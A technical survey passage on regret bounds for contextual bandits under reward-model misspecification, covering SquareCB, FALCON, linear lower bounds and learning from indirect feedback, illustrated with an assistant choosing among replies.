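
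### Why a learner can lose more than 2ε a round

With a million rounds, 100 replies and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the term $\varepsilon\sqrt{K}\,T$ is 500,000. Someone who knew $\bar f$ would lose at most $2\varepsilon T$, or 100,000. Both figures are orders of magnitude. With its constants, Foster and Rakhlin's bound is about 1.5 million, which is more than the largest possible regret. With 100 replies, the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.033.

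The gap between the two figures arises because squared error is an average. Suppose the assistant has sent all 100 replies equally often, and $\bar f$ is wrong by 0.05 on each. Apart from noise, the mean squared error of $\bar f$ is then 0.0025. A second function in $F$ that is exact on 99 replies but underrates the best one by 0.5 has the same mean squared error, $0.25/100 = 0.0025$. An oracle that is guaranteed only to achieve low squared error may return either function. If the assistant relies on the second, it can lose up to 0.5 a round, which is $\varepsilon\sqrt{K}$.

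A learner also changes its own training data when it acts on its predictions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated this with two actions and a context $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first action has mean reward 0 when $x$ is below 0.5 and 1 when it is above. The second always has mean reward 0.5. They ran FALCON+, a version of FALCON for general offline oracles, with straight lines as the reward models. Under uniform exploration, the best-fitting line for the first action is $-0.25+1.5x$, which crosses 0.5 where the best action changes. A policy that followed that line would have no regret, even though the line's worst-case distance from the true mean reward is 0.5.

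FALCON+ did much worse. In some epochs, it estimated a line close to the best one and chose well. It then played the first action almost only for $x$ above 0.5, where that action's mean reward is always 1. A line fitted to such data is nearly flat at 1, so the next epoch favoured the first action for low $x$ too. Those mistakes produced data on the first action at low $x$, so the following fit was good again, and the cycle repeated. Across 50 simulations, average regret fell at first, then rose as $\gamma$ grew and the choices became more concentrated, which is when the $\gamma\varepsilon^2T$ term dominates the SquareCB bound. Krishnamurthy and colleagues had earlier shown that LinUCB, a confidence-based method for linear models that does not use inverse-gap weighting, can also settle on a poor policy in this example.

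### The linear counterpart

A bound that grows with $\sqrt{K}$ is of little use when the number of actions, $K$, is in the thousands. In a linear model with $d$ features, trying some actions also gives information about the rest. Foster and colleagues use this structure to replace $K$ with $d$ in the bound.

Their algorithm replaces inverse-gap weighting with a distribution that balances predicted reward against the spread of the chosen features. It measures spread by the logarithm of the determinant of the feature covariance matrix, which becomes very negative if the learner neglects any direction. With this distribution, the exploration cost in the per-round inequality is at most $d/\gamma$ instead of $2K/\gamma$. The rest of the argument is unchanged and gives order

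$$\sqrt{dT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}}+\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T$$

For linear functions, $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}$ is of order $d\log T$, so the total is $d\sqrt{T}+\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T$ up to logarithmic factors. With ten features, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and a million rounds, the misspecification term is about 158,000, whether there are a hundred replies or a million. With four replies, inverse-gap weighting has a smaller misspecification term, $\varepsilon\sqrt{K}\,T$, which is 100,000.

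The factor $\sqrt{d}$ comes from extrapolation. Suppose there are $d=100$ features and 100 simple replies, each with a different feature equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Another reply has all 100 features equal to 0.1. The assistant tests the simple replies and finds that each satisfies 5% of users, so it estimates a weight of 0.05 for every feature. It then predicts $100\times0.1\times0.05=0.5$ for the untested reply, which actually satisfies nobody. The linear function that predicts 0 everywhere is never wrong by more than 0.05, but the assistant's prediction for the untested reply is wrong by 0.5, which is $\sqrt{100}=10$ times as much.

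### Lower bounds for linear models

An upper bound leaves open whether a better algorithm could avoid the extra factor. The first strong evidence that no algorithm can avoid it came from reinforcement learning. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade, Wang and Yang, 2020) describes a tree of successive choices with a reward at the end of only one path. A linear function of the features can closely approximate the value of every choice, yet the number of attempts a learner needs can grow exponentially with the depth of the tree.

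The same idea works in a bandit with a single context. Suppose there are a million replies to one question, each described by a unit vector of 10,000 features. One reply satisfies the user with probability 0.6 and the others never do. Random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and we can choose the million vectors so that no two have an inner product larger than 0.075 in absolute value. A linear function whose weights are 0.6 times the good reply's features predicts exactly 0.6 for that reply and at most $0.6\times0.075=0.045$ in absolute value for every other, so $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.045.

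Someone who knew this function would send the good reply at once. A learner who doesn't know it sees only failures until it tries that reply, and each failure rules out only one candidate. If the good reply is equally likely to be any of the million, the chance that the learner has tried it within $t$ rounds is at most $t$ in a million. Expected regret over a million rounds is therefore at least about 300,000, or 0.3 a round. Someone who knew the best function would have regret of at most $2\varepsilon=0.09$ a round.

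In general, the inner products can be as small as order $\sqrt{\log K/d}$, so a linear approximation with error $\varepsilon$ can hide a reward of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/\log K}$. Foster and Rakhlin, who credit the observation to Lattimore and Szepesvári, report the resulting lower bound of $\Omega(\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T)$ when $K$ is much larger than $d$. This bound applies to every algorithm, including those that do not use regression, but the construction needs very many actions. With 1,000 replies to the same question, a learner could try each of them several times early on and find the good one. The number of features must also be large compared with $\log K$. With a million replies and 100 features, the same calculation gives a hidden reward of only about $1.3\varepsilon$.

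Du and colleagues' result seemed to suggest that good features help little unless they are perfect. In *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019), Van Roy and Dong compared it with earlier positive results based on the eluder dimension, which measures how long a learner can keep being surprised by functions in a class, and argued that the results are compatible.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz made the reconciliation precise for linear bandits in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model* (2020). Finding an action within order $\varepsilon$ of the best can require trying nearly every action, but getting within order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ takes far fewer trials. This is because a well-chosen set of test actions limits how much extrapolation can magnify the misfit. Their proof uses a theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz on experimental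 design, which guarantees that such a set exists.

The disagreement therefore depends on how much accuracy one demands. In the example with a million replies, $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ is 4.5, which exceeds any possible reward, so the positive result gives no useful guarantee and there is no contradiction. With 100 features and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound on the loss is of order 0.1 a round, and the features are useful though imperfect. Foster and colleagues give Lattimore and colleagues' lower bound as $\Omega(d\sqrt{T}+\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T)$, which matches their own upper bound up to logarithms.

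### A lower bound for algorithms built on a function class

Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved a lower bound that also applies when there are few actions, but it uses the mean squared distance $B$ and covers only some algorithms. Their construction is essentially the example with one reply per topic. Every rule built from $F$ ignores the topic, so it sends the matching reply to a quarter of users on average and earns 0.2 a round. The best policy earns 0.8, so the regret is 0.6 a round, which equals $\sqrt{(K-1)B}=\sqrt{3\times0.12}$. For any $K\ge2$ and any $B$ up to $1/(2K)$, the same construction gives regret of at least $\sqrt{KB/2}$ a round, which matches their upper bound up to a constant.

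The theorem covers any algorithm that selects actions using the predictions of functions in $F$, or using a random mixture of such rules. These algorithms include SquareCB, FALCON, epsilon-greedy with a regression oracle, and Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible function at random and plays the action with the highest predicted reward. For methods based on upper confidence bounds, Krishnamurthy and colleagues argue only informally that the choices end up nearly greedy with respect to functions in $F$.

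An algorithm outside this group can have far lower regret. If the assistant ran a separate bandit for each of the four topics, its regret after a million rounds would be of order $\sqrt{4\times4\times1{,}000{,}000}=4{,}000$, compared with 600,000 for any rule built from $F$. The regret is large because the designer chose a class that cannot distinguish the topics. Even a person who knew every reward would incur regret of 0.6 a round if restricted to that class, so the example does not show that learning adds further regret.

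The example shows that the factor $\sqrt{K}$ is necessary when $B$ measures the misspecification, but it does not show this for the worst-case distance $\varepsilon_\infty$. With 100 topics and 100 replies, the loss is 0.792 a round. That is about ten times $\sqrt{B}$, consistent with $\sqrt{KB}$, but less than twice $\varepsilon_\infty$, which is 0.4. The bounds for linear models use $\varepsilon_\infty$, but their construction needs many actions. Neither the example nor these bounds prove that a learner with a general function class and few actions must lose order $\varepsilon_\infty\sqrt{K}$ a round.

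## When can the regret from misspecification be reduced?

SquareCB's misspecification term, $\varepsilon\sqrt{K}\,T$, is a worst-case bound, and the algorithm needs $\varepsilon$ as an input to achieve it. Some later algorithms match the bound without this input. Others improve on it when the problem has helpful structure, such as a best action whose expected reward is clearly higher than the rest, or when regret is measured against a benchmark that is easier to match than the true best policy.

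### When ε is unknown

SquareCB uses $\varepsilon$ to set $\gamma$, and a bad guess is expensive. If the designer uses a guess $\varepsilon'$ in place of the true level, the per-round bound from the previous section settles, for large $T$, at

$$\sqrt{2K}\left(\varepsilon'+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\varepsilon'}\right)+2\varepsilon$$

With four replies and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is 0.077 for the right guess. It rises to 0.306 if the guess is ten times too high, because the assistant explores too much, or ten times too low, because it relies too much on its predictions.

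The learner can't estimate $\varepsilon$ directly from its prediction errors. If a reply satisfies 80% of users, the correct prediction, 0.8, has a mean squared error of 0.16, and a prediction that is off by 0.05 has a mean squared error of 0.1625. To tell the two apart, the learner would need to know how much of the error is noise, which depends on $f^*$.

Foster and colleagues run $\lfloor\log T\rfloor$ copies of their algorithm instead of estimating $\varepsilon$. Each copy is tuned to a different guess: $e^{-1}$, $e^{-2}$ and so on. For a million rounds, that is 13 copies. Unless $\varepsilon$ is negligibly small, one guess is within a factor of $e$ of it, and using that guess multiplies the first term above by at most 1.54. A master bandit algorithm, whose actions are the copies, picks one to follow in each round and learns from the reward which copies do well.

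The difficulty is that a copy learns only in the rounds when the master picks it. The best copy may start badly, so the master picks it rarely, so it improves slowly and goes on looking bad. Let $\rho$ be one divided by the smallest probability with which the master has ever picked this copy. With prediction errors weighted to make up for the missed rounds, the copy tuned to $\varepsilon'$ has a weighted regret of at most

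$$\tfrac32\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{\rho}\big]\sqrt{dT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}}+\left(\Big(\frac{\varepsilon'}{\varepsilon_T}+\frac{\varepsilon_T}{\varepsilon'}\Big)\sqrt d+2\right)\varepsilon_T T$$

where $d$ equals $K$ if the actions share no features. Foster and colleagues choose a master whose own regret bound contains a negative term, $-\tfrac32\,\mathbb{E}[\sqrt\rho]\sqrt{dT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}}$, which cancels the first term exactly. Usually this trick is unavailable, because the designer must know the best copy's regret bound to set the size of the negative term. Here it works because $\rho$ multiplies only the part of the bound that does not involve $\varepsilon$.

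The total is of order

$$\sqrt{KT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}\log T}+\varepsilon_T\sqrt{K}\,T$$

for $K$ actions with no shared features. Not knowing $\varepsilon$ therefore costs a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$, about 3.7 after a million rounds, on the term that would be there anyway. The misspecification term keeps the same order.

Foster and colleagues bound expected regret. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) credits Hanna and colleagues with a high-probability version for linear models with independent contexts. It extends that guarantee to contexts that follow a Markov chain, where each context can depend on the one before.

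### Reverting to a safe policy

Krishnamurthy and colleagues do not need a master algorithm. Their Safe-FALCON starts by running FALCON while checking for a fall in reward. If it detects one, it permanently returns to an earlier policy.

The idea relies on how FALCON behaves under misspecification. Let $\xi(n)$ be the extra mean squared error from fitting the model to only $n$ rounds of data. While $\xi(n)$ is larger than the mean squared misfit $B$, regret per round falls at the same rate as under realizability. For a thousand candidate functions and 99% confidence, $\xi(n)$ is roughly $11.5/n$ if we set its constant to 1. With $\sqrt B=0.01$, regret per round keeps falling at that rate until the fits use about 115,000 rounds. By then it is of order $\sqrt{KB}$. Later it may rise, as it did in the simulation with the cycling straight lines.

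The learner does not know $B$, which would tell it when to stop, so Safe-FALCON computes a lower confidence limit on the mean reward of each finished epoch and keeps the highest limit so far, $l$. These limits use the rewards it received, not the model's predictions. Except with the chosen error probability, the best policy has a mean reward of at least $l$ per round. So if the good phase has not ended, the learner's total reward after $t$ rounds should be at least $tl$, minus an allowance for chance and for the regret that FALCON would have under realizability. Safe-FALCON checks this at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on of each epoch, and again at the epoch's end.

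If the total falls below the floor, the good phase is over. Safe-FALCON then uses the action probabilities of the epoch with the highest confidence limit in every later round. That policy's regret is of order $\sqrt{KB}$ a round, because by then the limit from the end of the good phase is in the running. If misspecification has begun to matter but the total stays above the floor, then the floor itself is high enough to bound the regret. In both cases

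$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=O\left(\sqrt{KB}\,T+\sqrt K\sum_{t}\sqrt{\xi(n_t)}\right)$$

with high probability, where $n_t$ is the number of rounds behind the model in use at round $t$. The second term is FALCON's regret under realizability, without the extra $\sqrt{\log T}$.

The constants are large, though. The test allows for an estimation error of $20.3\sqrt{K\xi}$ a round. In the example above, with four replies, this allowance is still 0.41 when the good phase ends, so a drop of 0.2 in average reward would pass the test at that point.

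Krishnamurthy and colleagues reran their simulation with Safe-FALCON and added a second test on each epoch's average reward. It detected the misspecification some time after epoch 12, and average regret no longer rose in later epochs. Regret per round then stayed constant in each run because the algorithm had stopped learning. They suggest continued experimentation after the switch as a possible improvement. Like FALCON, Safe-FALCON needs independent contexts, which the master algorithm does not.

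### Larger action sets and a bound for each context

FALCON's original analysis averages regret over contexts. Qin and Zhang instead bound the regret at each context, in terms of how inaccurate the fitted models are there. If the class contains $f^*$, a context where every fit has been accurate has low regret even when the fits are poor at other contexts. They suggest that this could matter for guaranteeing each patient's quality of treatment.

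Under misspecification, they use the worst-case distance $\varepsilon_\infty$ and average over contexts at the end. The result is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\tilde O\left(\sqrt{DT\log|F|}+\varepsilon_\infty\sqrt{D}\,T\right)$$

for a finite class. For ordinary regret, $D$ is $K$, or the number of features $d$ if rewards are linear in the features at each context. The algorithm makes only about $\log T$ calls to an offline oracle, but it sets $\gamma$ using $\varepsilon_\infty$, so the designer has to know that number. For four replies and $\varepsilon_\infty=0.01$, $\gamma$ levels off at 200, up to constants.

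A third choice of $D$ does reduce the misspecification term, by weakening the benchmark. In smoothed regret, the benchmark policy can give no action more than $1/h$ times its probability under uniform choice. Then $D=1/h$, regardless of the number of actions. With a million replies and $h=0.01$, the factor on $\varepsilon_\infty$ is $\sqrt{1/h}=10$ instead of $\sqrt K=1{,}000$.

This is consistent with the lower bound in which only one of a million replies is good. The smoothed competitor can send that reply with probability at most 0.0001, so it also gets almost no reward from it. Smoothing makes sense if many replies are about equally good, but its guarantee is nearly empty if only one is good.

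### When the best action wins by a clear margin

Let $\Delta$ be the smallest gap, over all contexts, between the mean reward of the best action and that of any worse one. If $2\varepsilon_\infty<\Delta$, someone who knew the closest function in $F$ would always choose the best action, because errors of at most $\varepsilon_\infty$ could not make a worse action look better. A learner with linear models needs a stronger condition, since extrapolation can magnify the misfit by a factor of $\sqrt d$. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) proves that if $\varepsilon_\infty$ is below order $\Delta/\sqrt d$, regret can stay below order $d^2/\Delta$ however long the learner runs.

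DS-OFUL differs from the ellipsoid method only in leaving most rounds out of the regression. In each round, it measures uncertainty about the chosen action by the width of the confidence interval relative to the ellipsoid's radius. It excludes the round if this relative width is below a threshold $\Gamma$.

Discarding data helps because misfit, unlike noise, does not average out. After $n$ rounds of data, the error in a prediction is at most of order

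$$\big(\sqrt d+\varepsilon_\infty\sqrt n\big)\times\text{width}$$

If the learner keeps every round, the number $n$ of kept rounds grows with $T$ and the confidence intervals become useless. DS-OFUL keeps only the rounds whose width is above $\Gamma$. Ignoring logarithms, there are at most about $d/\Gamma^2$ of these, because each one shrinks the confidence ellipsoid. So $\varepsilon_\infty\sqrt n$ never exceeds about $\varepsilon_\infty\sqrt d/\Gamma$, and the error in a discarded round is at most of order $\sqrt d\,\Gamma+\varepsilon_\infty\sqrt d$. Setting $\Gamma$ to a small multiple of $\Delta/\sqrt d$ makes the possible loss in a discarded round smaller than $\Delta$. Every suboptimal action loses at least $\Delta$, so the action chosen in that round must be optimal. All the regret therefore comes from the kept rounds, and there are only finitely many.

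This bound holds with high probability. Expected regret still grows like $\log T$, because regret could reach $T$ in the unlikely event that the bound fails. DS-OFUL also requires $\Delta$ as an input. An older algorithm, SupLinUCB, achieves a bound of the same order without this input by eliminating actions at successive thresholds of $1/2$, $1/4$, $1/8$ and so on, but its constant is much larger.

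Zhang, He and colleagues tested the methods on 100 fixed actions with 16 features, a misfit of 0.02 and a gap of about 0.18. The figures are averages over eight runs of 10,000 rounds.

| Method | Total regret | Regret in the last 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid method, all data | 405 | 4.9 |
| DS-OFUL, Γ = 0.05 | 236 | 0 |
| DS-OFUL, Γ = 0.08 | 412 | 22.4 |
| SupLinUCB | 748 | 0 |

The best threshold was close to $\Delta/\sqrt d=0.045$, as the theory suggests. A slightly larger threshold eliminated the advantage, and the standard deviation across runs was 567, so some runs must have performed very badly. The theorem does not cover this experiment. At 99% confidence and with the noise used here, its constants require a misfit below about 0.0001, but the actual misfit was over 200 times larger. DS-OFUL worked anyway, which suggests that the constants are pessimistic.

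Real problems may not meet even the looser condition. In a second test, the learner had to pick the cat from a pair of photographs, using 512 features from a neural network. The gap is 1, so $\Delta/\sqrt d$ is 0.044. To control the misfit, Zhang, He and colleagues removed the photographs that a linear function fitted badly. A misfit limit of 0.05 left fewer than a fifth of the 25,000 photographs. SupLinUCB's regret still levelled off at a limit of 0.1, but at 0.5 the methods did clearly worse.

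Another line of work changes the measure of misfit. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) allows more error on worse actions. In symbols, some linear function $\bar f$ satisfies

$$|\bar f(x,a)-f^*(x,a)|\le\rho\,\big(f^*(x,a^*)-f^*(x,a)\big)$$

for a constant $\rho$ below 1. The model must be exact for the best action, where the gap is zero, but can be far off for a terrible one. It then still ranks the best action first. With $\rho=0.2$, a reply that falls 0.5 short of the best may have an error of 0.1, and its predicted reward is still at least 0.4 below the best. A uniform limit of 0.1 would allow the same error on the best reply and on a close rival, which could swap them. Neither condition contains the other: a uniform limit tolerates a small error on the best action, and the gap-adjusted one does not.

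A large gap helps most when the class is also restricted, for example to linear functions, because Foster and Rakhlin's lower bound of order $\sqrt T$ for general classes holds even when the gap is large.

### Modelling only the differences between actions

To choose well, the assistant only needs to know which reply is better, not how satisfied users are overall. Suppose the long reply satisfies a user of expertise $x$ with probability $0.2+2.4x(1-x)$ and the short reply with probability $0.1+2.4x(1-x)$. Even the best straight line for each curve is off by up to 0.3. But the difference between the two probabilities is 0.1 for every user, which a straight line fits exactly.

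Statisticians call such a difference a treatment effect, and a subroutine that estimates it from data is a treatment-effect oracle. It fits easily into SquareCB, because inverse-gap weighting uses only differences between predictions. Adding the same number to every prediction in a round changes neither the probabilities nor the regret. We can therefore shift the predictions by their average error before applying the per-round inequality, which becomes

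$$\text{expected regret}\le\frac{2K}{\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{4}\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim p}\big(\hat f(a)-f^*(a)\big)$$

If the predictions are 0.3 too high for every reply, the mean squared error is 0.09 but the variance is 0.

Ordinary least squares does not aim for a small variance. If the assistant sends the long reply mainly to half-experts and the short one mainly to everyone else, it fits the two lines to different parts of the curve, and the difference between the lines comes out far too large. One way round this is to fit the observed reward with

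$$m(x)+\tau(x,a)-\sum_{a'}p(a')\,\tau(x,a')$$

where $\tau$ models the differences and $m(x)$ is any rough guess at the average reward. The last two terms together average to zero over the learner's random choice of action. An error in $m$ is therefore uncorrelated with them, and the expected squared error splits into three parts:

$$\text{noise}+\big(\text{average reward under }p-m(x)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim p}\big(\tau(x,a)-f^*(x,a)\big)$$

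Only the third part, which is the variance in the inequality, depends on $\tau$. If the class of $\tau$ contains the true differences, the rest of the SquareCB proof still holds and gives $\sqrt{2KT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}}$ with no misspecification term, where $\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}$ now refers to this regression. A poor $m$ makes the regression harder but does not bias it.

The remedy fails if the differences are complicated too. In the first example of misspecification, the short reply satisfies everyone with probability 0.55. The difference between the two replies' rewards therefore has the same shape as the long reply's reward, and a straight line again misses it by 0.3.

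### Comparing policies without a reward predictor

A learner can also do without $F$. It fixes a class of policies, uses the recorded data to estimate the reward each would have earned, and moves towards the policy with the highest estimate. The estimates use importance weighting, which multiplies each observed reward by the ratio of the policy's probability of choosing the recorded action to the learner's probability of choosing it.

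Suppose the assistant has chosen among its four replies uniformly at random, and we want to evaluate the policy that always sends the first. The weight is 4 when the assistant sent the first reply and 0 otherwise. The weighted rewards average $\tfrac14\times4\times0.8=0.8$, which is the policy's true value, and no model of the rewards is needed. However, a weighted reward has variance 2.56, compared with 0.16 if the assistant had sent the first reply every time, so the estimate needs 16 times as much data to be equally precise.

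Importance weighting uses no reward model, so $\varepsilon$ drops out of the bound. But the bound covers only regret against the best policy in the class, which may do badly. In the example with one reply per topic, every policy that ignores the topic loses 0.6 a round, so importance weighting over a class of such policies cannot do better.

*Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (Girard, Bibaut and colleagues, 2025) gives the first fast rates for this approach. Its algorithm caps the weights (at about 16 after a million rounds in the most favourable case) and penalises policies whose weights vary a lot, since their estimates are unreliable. Regret against the best policy in the class is of order $\log^2T$ at best, for classes with finitely many parameters.

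That rate requires every policy with close to the best expected reward to choose actions with nearly the same probabilities as the best policy. If $\pi^*$ now denotes the best policy in the class, the variance of the ratio $\pi^*(a|x)/\pi(a|x)$ must be at most a constant times the shortfall of $\pi$. If the variance is bounded only by the square root of the shortfall, the regret bound becomes $T^{1/3}$, up to logarithms, and it approaches $\sqrt T$ as the condition weakens further.

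The conditions also favour policies that never rule out an action completely. In an example by Girard and colleagues, every policy must give each of two actions a probability of at least $c$. With $c=0.05$ and a gap of 0.5, the best such policy loses 0.025 a round compared with always playing the better action. The $\log^2T$ regret bound does not include this loss, which adds up to 25,000 over a million rounds.

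Computation is the other obstacle. Least squares for a linear model has a simple formula, but the estimated reward of a policy that picks the higher of two lines is much harder to maximise. It stays flat as the lines move, then jumps when the policy changes its choice in some recorded round. Earlier algorithms relied on a subroutine for cost-sensitive classification, which penalises some mistakes more than others. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say that computational issues limit how far such methods can be implemented. Girard and colleagues assume a subroutine that finds the exact optimum over the policy class. Their algorithm calls it after every round, whereas FALCON refits its model only once per epoch.

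### Penalising changes from a reference policy

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) reports a misspecification term that is quadratic in $\varepsilon_\infty$, of order $\eta\,\varepsilon_\infty^2T$. This term applies to a different objective, the reward minus $1/\eta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learner's action probabilities are from those of a reference policy.

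The squared term is plausible because the best policy for this objective changes smoothly with the predicted rewards. A small error shifts its probabilities a little, and near a maximum a small shift barely lowers the objective. With two actions, $\eta=10$ and an error of 0.05 in each direction, using the closest function in $F$ would lose at most 0.0125 a round on the penalised objective, whereas ordinary regret could be up to 0.1. But the best penalised policy still sometimes plays the worse action. If the reference is uniform, it can lose up to about 0.028 a round compared with always playing the better action, so the smaller term does not imply equally small ordinary regret. The algorithm must also know $\varepsilon_\infty$.

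### What each remedy needs

All of these methods use the observed reward of the action they play. The bounds in the table omit constants and logarithmic factors, except for the power of $\log T$ in the policy-comparison row.

| Remedy | Regret bound | Main assumptions | Needs the chosen action's reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies under a master (Foster and colleagues) | $\sqrt{KT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}}+\varepsilon_T\sqrt K\,T$ | Online oracle; ε may be unknown | Yes, to train the copies and to choose among them |
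| Safe-FALCON (Krishnamurthy and colleagues) | $\sqrt{KT\log\lvert F\rvert}+\sqrt{KB}\,T$ | Independent contexts; known estimation rate; B may be unknown | Yes, for the fits and the test |
| Bound via each context (Qin and Zhang) | $\sqrt{DT\log\lvert F\rvert}+\varepsilon_\infty\sqrt D\,T$ | Independent contexts; known $\varepsilon_\infty$ | Yes, for the fits |
| Selecting data, or eliminating actions in levels (Zhang, He and colleagues) | $d^2/\Delta$, with high probability | Nearly linear rewards; $\varepsilon_\infty$ below order $\Delta/\sqrt d$ | Yes, for the fits |
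| Modelling differences | $\sqrt{KT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{Sq}}$ | The class contains the true differences | Yes, for the fits |
| Comparing policies (Girard and colleagues) | $\log^2T$ at best, against the best policy in the class | Near-best policies act alike; exact optimisation over policies | Yes, to weight it |
| Penalised objective (*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*) | $\eta\,(\text{class complexity}+\varepsilon_\infty^2T)$, on that objective | Known $\varepsilon_\infty$ | Yes, for the fits |

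## Why do these bounds fail when the reward is never observed?

All the remedies in the table need an observed reward, and an assistant that sees only remarks has none. It could turn each remark into a number, called a proxy reward, and pass it to the regression oracle as if it were the reward. SquareCB's proof would still hold, but it would bound only the regret measured in proxy rewards. True regret could still grow in proportion to $T$, for any of three reasons. The remarks may fit two opposite sets of rewards equally well. The proxy may be too low on average for the best reply. Or a reward model may be accurate on its training data but wrong about the replies that a new policy chooses more often.

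### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the assistant chooses between a long reply and a short one, and every user answers with remark A or remark B. There are two possible worlds.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long reply satisfies the user | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the short reply satisfies the user | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Meaning of A | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
| Chance of A after the long reply | 0.9 | 0.9 |
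| Chance of A after the short reply | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In World 2, the long reply fails nine times in ten, and each failure produces an A, so the remarks have the same probabilities as in World 1.

The assistant's choices depend only on past remarks and its own random numbers, so it sends the long reply the same expected number of times, $N$, in both worlds. Each mistake adds 0.8 to the regret, so expected regret is $0.8(T-N)$ in World 1 and $0.8N$ in World 2. The two sum to $0.8T$, so every algorithm has expected regret of at least $0.4T$ in at least one of the worlds, or 400,000 after a million rounds. Choosing between the replies with equal probability gives exactly $0.4T$ in both worlds, which is the smallest possible worst-case regret.

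Realizability holds here. The class $F$ could consist of two functions, one for each world, and the assistant could know every number in the table. The remarks are not noisy either, since anyone who knew which world it was could infer each reward from them. The setting violates the assumption that the learner observes the reward of the action it plays. With a single genuine rating, the assistant could tell the worlds apart, because it would learn what one remark means.

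*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) describes the same ambiguity for any number of actions. Every environment has a partner that produces the same data, in which each mean reward $f^*$ becomes $1-f^*$ and the feedback for success and failure is swapped. (The paper's printed example omits the swap, without which the data would differ.) Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest mean rewards for a context in the original environment. An action with mean reward $f^*$ has regret $M-f^*$ there and $f^*-m$ in the partner, so its two regrets always sum to $M-m$. For the four replies with mean rewards of 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum is 0.7, so regret is at least 0.35 a round in one of the two environments.

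Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) point out in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* that if users react in different ways, the meanings can be swapped for one user and not for another. Learning what A means to one user then doesn't establish what it means to the next. The learner needs some prior knowledge to tell an environment from its partner. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assume that the mean rewards of the $K$ actions add up to less than $K/2$, which can't be true of both.

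Even when feedback completely determines the reward, the learner may learn nothing from it. In another example from Xie and colleagues, the feedback repeats the context and the action. Suppose each user quotes the question and the assistant's reply, and exactly one of four replies is right. Someone who knew the right reply could tell from the quotation whether the assistant had succeeded, but the assistant could not, because it already knew what it had sent. There are four possible worlds, one for each reply that could be right, and the regrets in them add up to $3T$, so regret is at least $0.75T$ in at least one of them.

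Sorting feedback into clusters and treating one cluster as success can fail when the reward is never observed. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) shows this with ten constructed worlds. In each, the learner sees a handwritten digit, guesses its value, and receives a picture of a digit as feedback. In world $i$, a right guess produces a picture of $i$, and a wrong guess produces one of the other nine digits at random. Random guesses are right a tenth of the time, so each digit makes up a tenth of the feedback in every world. A method that uses only this feedback must therefore score the pictures the same way in all ten worlds. If it gives one digit the lowest score, then in the world where that digit means success, the policy with the highest score is always wrong.

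A learner can tell these ten worlds apart by relating feedback to contexts and actions, because in world $i$, digit $i$ appears only when the guess matches the context. The learner can't distinguish the swapped pair this way, since even the full records have identical probabilities in both worlds.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a further case, which arises in interactions with several steps. Suppose a conversation reaches a point where every final reply satisfies the user with the same probability $c$. All the replies then produce the same distribution of remarks, so the assistant cannot learn $c$ from the data. This does no harm if the assistant chooses only the final reply, since all the replies are equally good. But an assistant that can steer the conversation must also decide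 whether to bring it to that point. If the alternative satisfies the user half the time and $c$ could be 0 or 1, the two-world argument gives regret of at least $0.25T$ for one of those values. The 2026 analysis therefore requires the designer to supply $c$.

### More data does not remove bias

Now suppose the designer misinterprets the remarks. The assistant chooses between a complete reply, which satisfies 60% of users, and a partial reply, which satisfies 50%. It counts a follow-up question as success, with a proxy reward of 1, and anything else as 0. After the complete reply, 50% of satisfied users and 25% of dissatisfied users ask a follow-up question, so the mean proxy reward is $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.25=0.4$. The partial reply leaves more to ask about, so 80% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users ask one, and the mean is 0.5.

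For each reply, satisfied users are more likely than dissatisfied ones to ask a follow-up question. Yet using follow-up questions as a proxy for satisfaction still ranks the replies in the wrong order. This can happen because whether a user asks a follow-up question depends on the reply as well as on the user's satisfaction.

The proxy's bias is −0.2 for the complete reply and 0 for the partial one. An equal bias on both would be harmless because it would not change the difference between them. The order reverses when the biases differ by more than the true gap, which is 0.1 here.

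More data makes the assistant more likely to choose the wrong reply. After 100 trials of each reply, there is about an 8% chance that the complete reply, which is the correct choice, has the higher average proxy by luck. After 1,000 trials of each, the chance is about three in a million.

SquareCB's true regret also grows as it learns the proxy better. If it sends the complete reply in $N$ of $T$ rounds, its proxy regret is $0.1N$ and its true regret is $0.1(T-N)$. These add up to $0.1T$, so an upper bound of $B$ on proxy regret gives a lower bound of $0.1T - B$ on true regret. The table uses SquareCB's bound for two replies and a thousand candidate functions, one of which matches the mean proxy rewards.

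| Rounds | Upper bound on expected proxy regret | Lower bound on expected true regret | True regret per round, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
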